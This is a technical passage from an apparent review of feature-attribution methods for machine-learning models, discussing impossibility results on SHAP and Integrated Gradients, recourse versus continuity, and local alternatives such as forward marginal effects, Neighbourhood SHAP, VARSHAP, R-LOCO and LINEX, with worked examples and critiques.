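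Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof also works for classes of models with a limit on their slopes, if the limit is high enough. Suppose the user knows that no slope exceeds 5, the interval again runs from −1 to 1, and the baseline is at 1.1. A model that rises with slope 1 inside the interval has an output between 0.5 and 1.5 at the baseline, so its score at $x = 0$ lies between −1.5 and −0.5. A model that falls with slope 1 scores between 0.5 and 1.5, so the user can tell the two apart by the sign of the score. With the baseline at 1.2 or further away, both models can score 0, and the user can again no longer infer from the score whether the model rises or falls.

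Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about averages. They consider the models $f(t) = at^n - t$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and they explain the input $x = 1$. The question is how often the score and the derivative have different signs. For $n = 2$, the score under any complete method is

$$f(1) - \mathbb{E} f(X) = a\,\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^2]\big) - \big(1 - \mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

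If the baseline has mean zero and $\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 1/2$, this equals $a/2 - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 2. The derivative is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 1/2. The signs differ when $a$ lies between 1/2 and 2, which happens with probability 0.286.

The paper states that the probability that the signs differ lies between 0.25 and 0.5 whenever $\mathbb{E}[X^n]$ is between 1/2 and 1. This condition is incomplete because the proof in the appendix leaves out the term $\mathbb{E}[X]$. For example, a baseline fixed at 0.8 satisfies the condition for $n = 2$, since $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The score is then $0.36a - 0.2$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.556. But the signs differ with a probability of only 0.019, because the average slope between 0.8 and 1 is too close to the derivative at 1. The stated range does hold if $\mathbb{E}[X] = 0$ and $1/2 \le \mathbb{E}[X^n] < 1$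 or, more generally, if $\mathbb{E}[X^n] < 1$ and $1 - \mathbb{E}[X]$ is at least twice $1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n]$.

The disagreement can be a real effect of distance. One baseline that meets the corrected condition takes the values −0.71 and +0.71 with equal probability. The explained input is above both values, so the score cannot be negative because the input is lower than the baseline.

Using only the sign of the score gives an error rate of 29%, which is barely better than ignoring the attribution. The derivative is negative for 69% of these models, so someone who always answered "falling" would be wrong 31% of the time. The exact score $\phi$ is much more informative. A user who knows the class of models and the baseline can use it to calculate $a = 2\phi + 2$, and the derivative is then $4\phi + 3$. In a class with a single unknown number, a comparison with a distant baseline can therefore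 determine the slope at $x$.

### Experiments on trained networks

To see what happens with trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments in 2022 on eight datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age), and three were sets of small images (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs per network. For images, they sampled ten pixels instead of testing every one.

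They obtained the correct answers by moving one feature at a time. They made 20 copies of each input, with the feature shifted by up to a tenth of its range in the dataset, and recorded the outputs. Other widths, from 1% to 50% of the range, gave similar results. They then set two tasks:

- In the recourse task, the user has to say whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it. The rule answers yes if the score exceeds a threshold.
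- In the spurious-feature task, the user has to say whether the output is sensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues call it sensitive if the output varies more over the 20 copies than it does in 80% of a set of reference cases. The rule answers yes if the absolute value of the score exceeds a threshold.

For each task they tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Random guessing gives the diagonal of this plot.

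SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, which for the tables is each feature's mean, than with a baseline of each feature's minimum. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables but not on others. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for the tables were simpler, so slopes near the input predicted more.

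These results show that the rules people use can fail on trained networks, but they don't show that distance is the cause. SHAP and Integrated Gradients report contributions, whereas the recourse task depends on a slope. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of +1 for half its features and −1 for the others, and the features are distributed symmetrically around their means. If the baseline is the mean, each feature's score is its coefficient times its displacement from the mean, and this product has the same distribution for both coefficients. SHAP would therefore fall exactly on the diagonal in the recourse task, even though the model's slopes are the same everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues write that all methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, but this is true only if the user divides each score by the feature's displacement from the baseline, which their rules don't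 do.

The same distinction may explain why the minimum was the better baseline. No feature lies below its minimum, so the displacement is never negative and the contribution has the same sign as the average slope along the path. An experiment that divided the scores by the displacement would show how much of the failure remains. This criticism does not apply to the theorem, because its rule $h$ can be any function of the scores for a known input and baseline, including one that divides by the displacement.

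The experiments are also a weak test of LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues define LIME as a linear fit without an intercept, with a penalty of 1 on the squared coefficients and noise of variance 0.1. For a single feature at $x = 1$, the coefficient is then $(\bar f + 0.1\,\bar g)/2.1$, where $\bar f$ is the average output and $\bar g$ the average slope over the noise. The coefficient therefore depends far more on the level of the output than on how the output changes.

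### Recourse and continuity

An applicant who wants a better decision needs to know which way to change her features. She might also expect people with nearly the same features to get nearly the same advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can guarantee both for every model.

Their definition of recourse allows the user to move at most a distance $\delta$ from her input $x$. A utility function measures what she gains by changing $x$ to $y$, and she is satisfied if the gain is at least $\tau$. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some $y$ within reach satisfies her, the attribution points towards such a $y$:

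$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0.$$

If no change within the user's reach would satisfy her, any attribution is allowed. If several directions help, the attribution may point in any of them, and its length does not matter. A method is robust if $\varphi(x)$ varies continuously with $x$.

The theorem applies to any positive $\delta$ and any utility that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, except in trivial cases where nobody can gain enough or everybody is already satisfied. For each such choice, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Many models do have an attribution with both properties, but no method can provide one for every model.

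A model with one feature, $f(x) = x^2$, shows why. Suppose the user can move by 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right raises it by $2x + 1$, which is enough if $x \ge -0.25$. Moving left is enough if $x \le 0.25$. The attribution must therefore be negative for every $x$ below −0.25 and positive for every $x$ above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them. At that point it gives the user no direction, even though moving either way would raise the output enough.

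SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for this model at every noise level, so it fails only at $x = 0$. A continuous attribution can thus fail at just one input, though the theorem does not establish how many inputs must fail in general. Keeping recourse at every input requires accepting a jump in the attribution. Fokkema and colleagues argue that a jump affects a whole neighbourhood of users, because each can find a similar person who received very different advice. Here both pieces of advice would be correct, since either direction works near zero.

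Integrated Gradients fails on more inputs in the second example, but for a different reason. The model is $e^{-x^2}$, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to reduce the output by a given factor. The score is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative on both sides of zero. If the user followed the sign at an input above $\delta$, she would move left, towards the peak, when she should move right. She would again be mistaking a contribution for a slope. Dividing the score by $x$ gives the average slope from the baseline, which is negative for positive $x$ and correctly implies that raising $x$ lowers the output. With this change, the method fails only at $x = 0$.

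Fokkema and colleagues also built an example with profile pictures. The model accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, measured by the squared difference of their averages. When the two are equally bright, the model rejects the picture and the gradient is zero for every pixel, even though the user could get it accepted by lightening or darkening the background. On such a picture, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and two versions of LIME all gave flat maps, which don't show the user what to change.

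Whether recourse and continuity conflict depends on how far users can move. Consider a single feature, and leave aside users who are already satisfied. Suppose we assign everyone who has recourse to a "left" or "right" group, according to a direction in which they can reach acceptance. Fokkema and colleagues show that recourse and continuity are compatible exactly when this can be done so that neither group contains or touches a boundary point of the other. For example, suppose a model accepts an input if $x$ is at least 2 or at most −2. If users can move by 1, only those between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1 can reach acceptance, and a continuous attribution can change sign in the gap between the two groups. If they can move by 2 or more, everyone has recourse, the gap closes, and no continuous attribution can provide recourse for all of them.

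There is no conflict if the accepted inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This is true for every linear classifier. When the set is convex, an attribution that points to the nearest accepted input varies continuously. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting several directions at once, so that the advice doesn't have to jump from one to another.

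The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on a distant baseline, but this one does not refer to how a method computes its scores, so it applies to methods with any neighbourhood. It concerns inputs where the right direction changes, whereas their counterexamples exist at every input.

### How much an explanation rules out

Both results concern whether a user can answer a particular question from an attribution. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether the attribution gives the user any information about the model at other inputs.

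They start from a class $\mathcal F$ of models that the user considers possible. She learns the prediction $f(x_0)$, which leaves the models that agree with it, $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. She then learns the explanation, which leaves a smaller set or the same one:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : g \text{ has the same explanation as } f \text{ at } x_0 \,\}.$$

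Ruling out a few odd models is not enough for the explanation to count as informative. The remaining set must also have a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\, \sup_{g \in \mathcal F}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are random inputs from the data distribution, and each label $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the complexity stays the same, the remaining models can still fit random labels as well as before.

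For linear models the gradient is as informative as possible, because the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. At the opposite extreme, a decision tree's gradient is zero at almost every input, which rules out only trees with a jump exactly at $x_0$ and leaves the complexity unchanged. The table lists their main results for gradients and for SHAP with independent filling.

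| What the user knows about the model | Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded coefficients | Gradient | Yes |
| Differentiable and within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function | Gradient | No |
| Differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | Gradient | No |
| Differentiable, with bounded slopes | Gradient | No |
| Differentiable, with bounded slopes and bounded curvature | Gradient | Yes |
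| Polynomial of any degree, with outputs between −1 and 1 | Gradient | No |
| Polynomial of bounded degree, with bounded coefficients | Gradient | Yes |
| Decision tree of limited depth | SHAP | Yes, for large enough $n$ |
| Decision tree of any depth | SHAP | No |
| Sum of one-feature trees of any depth | SHAP | No |

The negative results for differentiable functions come from changing a model very near $x_0$. A random sample of $n$ inputs almost never includes $x_0$, so some small region around $x_0$ contains none of them. One can change the function inside this region to give it the required gradient at $x_0$, while keeping its value at $x_0$ and at every sampled input. Restricting the class to models with that gradient therefore doesn't reduce how well it can fit the sample. The rippled function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ belongs to the class in the second row.

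The argument for SHAP is less obvious, since SHAP uses the model's behaviour over the whole population. With independent filling, the scores at $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A tree of unlimited depth can fit each sampled input inside a tiny box that contains no input that shares a feature value with $x_0$. If the boxes are small enough, they also hardly affect the average output, so the rest of the tree can produce whatever scores the explanation requires.

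Completeness requires a shallow tree's average output to equal the prediction minus the sum of the scores. If the tree needs all its leaves to fit the sample, it cannot also adjust its average to meet this requirement, so the explanation rules out some of the trees that fit the sample.

The result for sums of one-feature trees shows that interactions are not the reason for the next-to-last "No" for SHAP. In such a model, each score is correct at $x_0$, but the feature's effect could still take almost any value at other inputs.

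SHAP can also fail on a simple class of models if the data do not fill the input space. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, so all the data lie on a diagonal line, and models that are constant on the cells of a known grid and average zero over the data. Independent filling evaluates the model off the diagonal, where no data lie. Changing the model's outputs there can produce the required scores without changing any realistic prediction. When the data cover the whole square and the average is not known in advance, SHAP is informative for models on the same kind of grid, given a large enough sample.

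An explanation can be "informative" without being useful in practice, because any reduction in complexity counts. Suppose that a function of one feature has slopes of at most 1 and second derivatives of at most 10. If we know only the prediction $f(x_0)$, the output at a distance of 1 could differ from it by up to 1. If we also know that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero, the output can differ by at most 0.95, because the slope can reach its limit only after a distance of 0.1. At a distance of 0.05, knowing that the gradient is zero reduces the possible difference from 0.05 to 0.0125. The gradient is formally informative, but most of what it reveals concerns inputs close to $x_0$. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not measure the amount of information, and they leave open how much curvature is compatible with a useful explanation.

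An attribution that is "not informative" can still be correct. Over all differentiable functions, the gradient still gives the exact slope at $x_0$, and SHAP still gives the exact difference between a deep tree's prediction and its average output. The negative results concern what a user can infer from these numbers about the model at other inputs without further assumptions. A trained network may well be smoother than the worst function in its class, but this helps the user only if she knows it. Günther and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose such properties, or to state a region in which the explanation hardly changes.

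Collecting more explanations does not necessarily help. Günther and colleagues argue that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, since one can make the same local alterations at each explained input. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a related problem, in which an auditor or a group of users suspects that a provider's explanations are false. They pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes.

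## Choosing, restricting and reporting the neighbourhood

The most direct way to learn what a change does to a prediction is to make the change and run the model again. If the loan applicant expects a pay rise of $5,000, the difference between the predictions at her present income and at the higher income is the exact effect of the rise on the bank's estimate. This holds whatever the shape of the model, and the calculation needs no baseline, kernel or noise level.

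### Varying one feature over several steps

Someone who doesn't know how large the change will be can test several sizes:

1. Choose the output to explain and one feature, and hold the other features at their present values.
2. Choose a set of step sizes that includes the most likely change, some smaller ones and some larger ones.
3. Run the model after raising the feature by each step, and again after lowering it.
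4. Subtract the original prediction each time, and record the sign and size of the result.
5. Mark every step that leads to an implausible input.
6. Report the range of steps over which the sign stays the same.

For the cubic $x - x^3$ at $x = 0.5$, where the derivative is +0.25, four step sizes give these changes in output:

| Step size | Feature raised | Feature lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.009 | −0.039 |
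| 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 1 | −2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −13.5 | +1.5 |

If a higher output is better, someone who can change the feature by 0.1 should raise it, and someone who can change it by 2 should lower it. Steps of 0.5 or 1 lower the output in either direction, so no single score could describe the feature's effect at all four step sizes.

A coarse set of steps can miss a reversal between two tested values. A known limit $L$ on the size of the slope can rule this out. If neighbouring test values are a distance $g$ apart, the output anywhere between them differs from the output at the nearer one by at most $Lg/2$. So if both recorded changes have the same sign and are larger than $Lg/2$ in size, the sign holds throughout the gap.

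With $d$ features and $k$ step sizes, the procedure takes $2kd + 1$ runs of the model. For 24 features and four step sizes, that is 193 runs, compared with about 17 million for exact Shapley values with a single baseline. But an image with 100,000 pixel values would need 800,001 runs.

Changing one feature at a time also misses interactions. Suppose again that the bank lends the smaller of an income limit and a collateral limit, and an applicant has both limits at 1. Raising either one alone leaves her loan unchanged, but raising both by 1 doubles it. Testing all pairs of 24 features, with the same eight changes to each feature, would take another 17,664 runs, and testing every combination of all 24 would take about $8 \times 10^{22}$.

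Some steps lead to inputs unlike any in the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a quadratic relationship with $x$ between −5 and 5, then measured the effect of raising $x$ by 1. For every $x$ above 4, the step ended outside the training range, and the effects became irregular. They recommend shortening such a step so that it ends within the data, and leaving out inputs that already lie outside. This advice suits someone studying the relationship in the data, but an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model will decide needs the model's actual output, even if the training data support it poorly.

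### Forward marginal effects and the non-linearity measure

The forward difference that Scholbeck and colleagues recommend in place of the derivative also works for several features at once. They call it the forward marginal effect:

$$\mathrm{FME}(x, h) = f(x + h) - f(x),$$

where the vector $h$ has a zero for every feature that stays the same. It therefore captures interactions along the chosen step, such as the doubled loan. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023), in *fmeffects*, present software for the method and advise choosing a step with a natural meaning. Without such context they suggest one unit or one standard deviation. For a category, the step is a switch. To measure the effect of rain on predicted bicycle rentals, they switch each dry day to rain and leave out the days that were already wet.

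The non-linearity measure that accompanies the forward marginal effect extends to several features in the same way. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along the step, and let $\bar f$ be the mean output on the way. Then

$$\mathrm{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \big(f(x + th) - f(x) - t\,\mathrm{FME}\big)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(f(x + th) - \bar f\big)^2\,dt}.$$

For the cubic at 0, the two integrals are $8h^6/105$ and $h^2/12 - 3h^4/20 + 9h^6/112$, which gives

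$$\mathrm{NLM} = 1 - \frac{8h^4/105}{1/12 - 3h^2/20 + 9h^4/112}.$$

The measure reaches zero at about $h = 0.75$, where the secant slope is still positive, so it can serve as a warning before the slope changes sign at $h = 1$. One can also fix a value of the measure and look for the matching step, as Scholbeck and colleagues suggest. The longest step from 0 with a value of at least 0.9 is about 0.51.

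Scholbeck and colleagues treat any value below 0 as a sign of non-linearity, but this threshold can fail for very long steps. At $h = 10$ the cubic's measure rises back to 0.03, although the secant slope is −99 and the derivative at the input is +1. The far end of the step dominates both integrals, so the small rise near the input has little effect on the measure. The measure can also be close to 1 when the slope repeatedly changes sign along the step. For example, it is about 0.999 for the function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ and a step of 1 from 0.

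In one of Scholbeck and colleagues' simulations, the output is $x$ for negative $x$ and $5\sin(2x)$ otherwise, and the step is 2. From $x = -3$, the output rises linearly by 2, so half a step has half the effect. From $x = 1$, a full step lowers the output by 5.9, but half a step lowers it by 8.3. The measure distinguishes these cases with a single number, which is useful when the step involves too many features to plot. For such steps, it covers only the path on which all the features change in proportion, a limitation that Löwe and colleagues acknowledge.

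### A nearby background for SHAP

People who want to divide a prediction among all its features, instead of testing one change, can restrict the background population. Neighbourhood SHAP, the method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, keeps SHAP's rule for sharing credit but gives more weight to background inputs that resemble the explained one. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the background inputs. When only the features in $S$ have their explained values, the output becomes the weighted average

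$$v_\sigma(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S, z_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight $w_i$ falls with distance at a rate set by the kernel width $\sigma$, and the distance is measured only over the absent features, $\bar S$. So to remove the loan applicant's income, the method draws mostly on people with similar incomes, whatever their debts. The scores add up to the prediction minus the weighted average output around $x$.

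For the model that jumps from $-x_2^2$ to $2x_2^2$ as $x_1$ rises above 0, SHAP and tabular LIME scores do not depend on the distance from the jump. With $x_2 = 2$ and standard normal features, SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 3.75 at every positive $x_1$. Neighbourhood SHAP with $\sigma = 1$ gives 4.16 at $x_1 = 0.1$, 1.14 at $x_1 = 1$ and 0.002 at $x_1 = 3$, because background inputs beyond the jump carry less of the total weight as $x_1$ increases.

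Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also fitted a linear model near the input. For $x_1$ between −0.4 and 0, it gave $x_2$ a positive score, although raising $x_2$ lowers the output there. The fit includes points from the other side of the jump, where the slope in $x_2$ is +8 instead of −4 at $x_2 = 2$. The fitted slope becomes positive once more than a third of the points lie on that side. Neighbourhood SHAP gives the correct negative score because half of its comparisons hold $x_1$ at the value being explained.

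Restricting the background can reverse a contribution's sign. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe an input at a local minimum where the output is still above the population average. For example, take $x^2 - x^4$ at $x = 0$, with a standard normal feature. SHAP scores the feature +2, because the average output is −2. If background points are weighted by $\exp(-x^2/\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the score is −0.07, because the output is slightly higher on both sides of the input. The sign changes at $\sigma = 1$. Both scores are contributions, so the reversal is due only to the size of the neighbourhood.

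Even a nearby background doesn't reliably give the direction of a slope. The kernel weights never reach zero, so the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods still applies in the worst case.

In experiments in 2021, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that Neighbourhood SHAP gave sparser attributions than SHAP, ran the model on more plausible inputs and was harder to manipulate. A developer can make an unfair model appear fair by training it to recognise SHAP's artificial mixtures of two people and give fair outputs on them. Neighbourhood SHAP mixes similar people, and these mixtures are harder to tell from real people.

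The user still has to choose $\sigma$. A narrow width leaves few effective background inputs where data are sparse. One rule from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues adapts the width so that the closest quarter of the observations receives at most three quarters of the weight. They also recommend plotting the scores over a range of widths to show where a score changes sign. This requires no further runs of the model, since only the weights change.

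A second method, Smoothed SHAP, averages ordinary SHAP scores over inputs near the explained one. It suits features with measurement error or daily variation, such as body weight. Each feature can have its own neighbourhood width, with zero for a fixed feature such as age. Every score in the average still comes from a comparison with the whole population, so smoothing makes the explanation more stable but does not make its background local.

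### Measuring variance instead of the average

*VARSHAP* (2025) replaces the average output in SHAP's formula with the variance of the output under local noise. The noise is Gaussian and centred on the explained input. Its variance for feature $j$ is $\alpha\hat\sigma_j^2$, where $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is the feature's variance in the training data and the user chooses $\alpha$. Let $V(S)$ be the variance of the output when the features in $S$ stay fixed and the others receive noise. The score of feature $j$ is the average of $V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)$ over the sets $S$ without $j$, weighted as in SHAP.

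In a linear model with slope $w_j$, this equals $-w_j^2\,\alpha\,\hat\sigma_j^2$. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, so the noise has a standard deviation of $10,000. With a slope of 0.01 per thousand dollars, income's score is $-(0.01 \times 10)^2 = -0.01$. The minus sign means only that fixing her income reduces the variance, and a slope of −0.01 would give the same score.

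*VARSHAP* derives the use of variance from a set of conditions, including that adding a constant to the model must not affect the scores and that increases and decreases in output must count equally. Because of the second condition, the scores cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, but opposite effects within a feature cannot cancel. For the cubic at 0 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.577, SmoothGrad's expected score is zero, but the output's variance is 0.22.

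VARSHAP scores can still be positive or negative, because fixing a feature sometimes makes the output more variable. For example, for $x_2 e^{-x_1^2}$ at $(0, 0)$ with unit noise, moving $x_1$ away from 0 dampens the effect of $x_2$, so holding $x_1$ at 0 increases the variance. The scores are +0.28 for $x_1$ and −0.72 for $x_2$. The positive score does not mean that raising $x_1$ raises the output.

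*VARSHAP* reports better results than SHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data, and presents its method as resistant to shifts in the global data distribution. Such shifts don't move the centre of the neighbourhood, but they can change its width. If the standard deviation of incomes in the training data doubled, the applicant's score would go from −0.01 to −0.04, even though the model and her application stayed the same. Setting the width of the noise to a fixed dollar amount would avoid this.

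### Letting the data define the region

Amoukou and Brunel drop the fixed width altogether. They start from models that use different linear formulas in different regions, such as

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

A bank might use one formula for existing customers and another for new ones. An existing customer's prediction doesn't use the second formula, so small changes to $x_3$ or $x_4$ don't affect it. SHAP can still give both features non-zero scores. When it treats $x_6$ as absent, it fills in both positive and negative values from the background data, and some of these switch the model to the new-customer formula. If all features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, an existing customer's scores for the first four features are $0.75x_1$, $0.75x_2$, $0.25x_3$ and $0.25x_4$.

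Their theorem extends this to any model that is linear on each of several box-shaped regions. A feature's Shapley value can depend on its coefficients in regions that do not contain the explained input. Amoukou and Brunel call such features locally and globally irrelevant, but their definition of "globally irrelevant" covers only features that do not mark the boundary of a region. A feature that the model uses nowhere still scores zero when the features are independent. The scores for $x_3$ and $x_4$ are also correct as comparisons with a population that includes new customers, but they are not evidence that the features matter near this customer.

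Their alternative, R-LOCO, stands for Regional Leave Out COvariates:

1. Train one model on all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each observation, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. Group observations for which these losses are similar.
4. Assign a new input to the group with the smallest total distance from it.
5. Report the group's average loss for each feature as the feature's importance.

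As printed, the fourth step adds up the distances to all members of a group, which favours small groups. Averaging the distances would remove this bias.

In the example, leaving out $x_1$ adds an average squared error of 1/3 for existing customers and none for new customers, while leaving out $x_3$ does the reverse, so the losses distinguish the two formulas. Under a second theorem, the scores for a group that lies entirely inside one region do not depend on the coefficients in other regions. The score for $x_6$ is an exception. This feature determines which formula applies, so its importance depends on both formulas. Its average loss among existing customers is 1/3, but would be 5/6 if the coefficients in the formula for new customers were 2 instead of 1.

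Amoukou and Brunel tested whether the highest-scoring features were the ones in the active formula. They used the model above, one with squares and square roots, and one with interactions. They left out the features that mark the regions. The table gives the share of correct features.

| Method | Linear | Non-linear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
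| R-LOCO, grouping by input values | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| One global score per feature | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The figure of 0.41 is hard to reconcile with the exact Shapley values for the linear model. About 80% of the features selected by ranking these values by size would be correct. The errors arise mainly because a feature in the active formula gets a low score when its value is near the average. R-LOCO avoids this by giving every member of a group the same score, but it therefore can't distinguish a customer with an average $x_1$ from one with an extreme $x_1$. The test measures how well a method finds the right formula, which R-LOCO does well.

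Amoukou and Brunel set the most important features to zero in two real tabular datasets and measured the loss of accuracy. R-LOCO had the best results on the diabetes data. On the California housing data, it did best for the first three features, but another regional method was slightly ahead after that.

R-LOCO can fail to find a region where a feature's effect is reversed. Amoukou and Brunel give the example $x_2\,\mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$, where the slope in $x_2$ is −1 for negative $x_1$ and +1 for positive $x_1$. The squared losses are the same in both regions, so grouping by them cannot separate the two. They propose adding the signed difference between the predictions with and without each feature. This still fails here if $x_2$ takes both signs, because the inputs $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ get identical values. Grouping inputs by how the prediction changes after a step in $x_2$ would separate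 the regions.

Scholbeck and colleagues group inputs this way. They compute the forward marginal effect of one step for every observation, then fit a decision tree that splits the data into subsets with similar effects. On a 2022 model of Boston house prices, adding one room raised the predicted price by $5,430 on average, with a standard deviation of 68% of that average. One subset contained the 113 districts with at most 6.43 rooms per dwelling and at most 11.4% of residents of lower social status. In that subset, the average was $6,790 and the standard deviation was only 31% of it. Decision trees are unstable, so slightly different data could produce other subsets.

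Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, in *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, also search for neighbourhoods around the explained input where the model or data behaves stably. They prove that their method, ℓ-MCR, detects such neighbourhoods consistently. Within them, it measures how much predictive accuracy depends on each feature across all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. This guards against conclusions that hold for only one of several equally good models. Like R-LOCO, it measures importance for accuracy, so an applicant cannot learn from it which way to change a feature.

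### Keeping only directions that agree

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) uses a method called LINEX to address the direction of a feature's effect. LINEX draws two or more sets of samples near the input, called environments, and fits a linear model to each. The attribution is the sum of these models' coefficients, each of which is limited to an absolute value of at most $\gamma$. The algorithm adjusts one model at a time so that the sum fits that model's environment as well as possible.

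If separate fits in two environments would give slopes of 3 and −1, the algorithm raises the first coefficient to $\gamma$ and lowers the second to $-\gamma$, so their sum is zero. If the slopes are 3 and 1, the first coefficient again stops at $\gamma$, but the second settles at $1 - \gamma$, so the sum is 1. For two environments with independent features, the paper proves that the sum is zero when the slopes have opposite signs and equals the smaller slope when they have the same sign.

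Whether LINEX detects a reversal with distance depends on how its environments differ. In the experiments, they are random resamples of the same neighbourhood, with the same width. For the cubic at 0 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the fitted slope is close to −2 in both environments, so LINEX would report about −2 although the derivative is +1. Using one narrow and one wide environment would reveal the conflict. Reducing the noise to 0.3 in one environment would give a slope of +0.73 there, and LINEX would combine this with the −2 from the wider environment to give zero.

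On the Iris data, the signs of LINEX's attributions were more consistent than those of LIME's, with a score of 0.80 against 0.65, where 1 means no sign ever changed. The two methods had about the same error in reproducing the model's predictions. On Fashion-MNIST, LINEX was much less accurate than MeLIME, a variant of LIME that draws realistic samples, with a mean error of 0.100 against 0.001. In a trial at a financial company, experts considered LINEX's attributions, especially their signs, sensible for 913 of 1,000 invoices, though this shows agreement with the experts' expectations rather than with the model.

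A zero from LINEX is also ambiguous, because LINEX gives zero both to features that the model ignores and to features with conflicting effects. Reporting the slopes from each environment would distinguish the two cases. Choosing the smaller slope is cautious for someone who hopes to benefit from a change, but it can understate the harm of a change in the wrong direction.

### What each method leaves to the user

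None of these methods removes the choice of neighbourhood, but they place it in different hands.

| Method | Who or what sets the region | Guarantee | Remaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward marginal effects | The user, through the step | Exact change in output for that step | Step size and direction |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | The user's width and the data | Scores add up to the prediction minus the local average | Width and distance measure |
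| VARSHAP | The user's $\alpha$ and the spread of the data | Scores add up to minus the local variance | $\alpha$ and type of noise |
| R-LOCO | A grouping algorithm | No influence from other regions if the group lies inside one, except on features that mark the regions | Grouping method and measure of loss |
| ℓ-MCR | A search for stable neighbourhoods | Consistent detection of such neighbourhoods | How well a model must perform to count |
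| LINEX | The user, through the sampling | For two environments, zero if the signs conflict | Number and type of environments, and $\gamma$ |

Only the forward marginal effect gives an exact answer about a particular change, but the user must know which change she wants to examine. Neighbourhood SHAP is suited to comparing a person with similar people. R-LOCO and ℓ-MCR are more useful to a developer who suspects that a model works differently for different groups but doesn't know where the boundaries between them lie.

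### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The table applies it to the loan applicant's scores of −0.20, +0.06 and −0.04, assuming they come from an exact SHAP calculation.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Linear model, estimated probability of repayment, one applicant |
| Features and display | Income, credit score and debt, with signed scores |
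| Baseline | All past applicants, average output 0.60 |
| Meaning of absence, or distribution of perturbations | Values drawn from past applicants, independently of the features kept |
| Path, orderings or sampling | All six orderings of the three features |
| Axioms | Complete: the scores add up to −0.18 |
| Approximation and randomness | None |
| Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the model's coefficients are random |
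| Faithfulness and stability | Prediction error for stated changes, and scores for similar applicants |
| Known failure modes | Implausible combinations of income and debt |

The third, fourth and fifth items largely determine the neighbourhood. For LIME, the fourth should include the kernel width and the centre of the samples. For the ninth, the test's perturbations should match the changes covered by the study's claims, because tests at different scales favour different attributions.

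Sarpong and Commey also suggest investigating a disagreement between two methods by first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent features, and finally measuring each method's approximation error. The methods disagree in substance only if all of these match.

Some of their summaries of other work are inaccurate. They cite the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that methods must disagree with one another. The theorem is about what a user can infer from an attribution, and it would hold even if all complete and linear methods agreed. They also write that methods complete in expectation minimise infidelity, but the attribution that minimises it is the least-squares fit that Yeh and colleagues derived.

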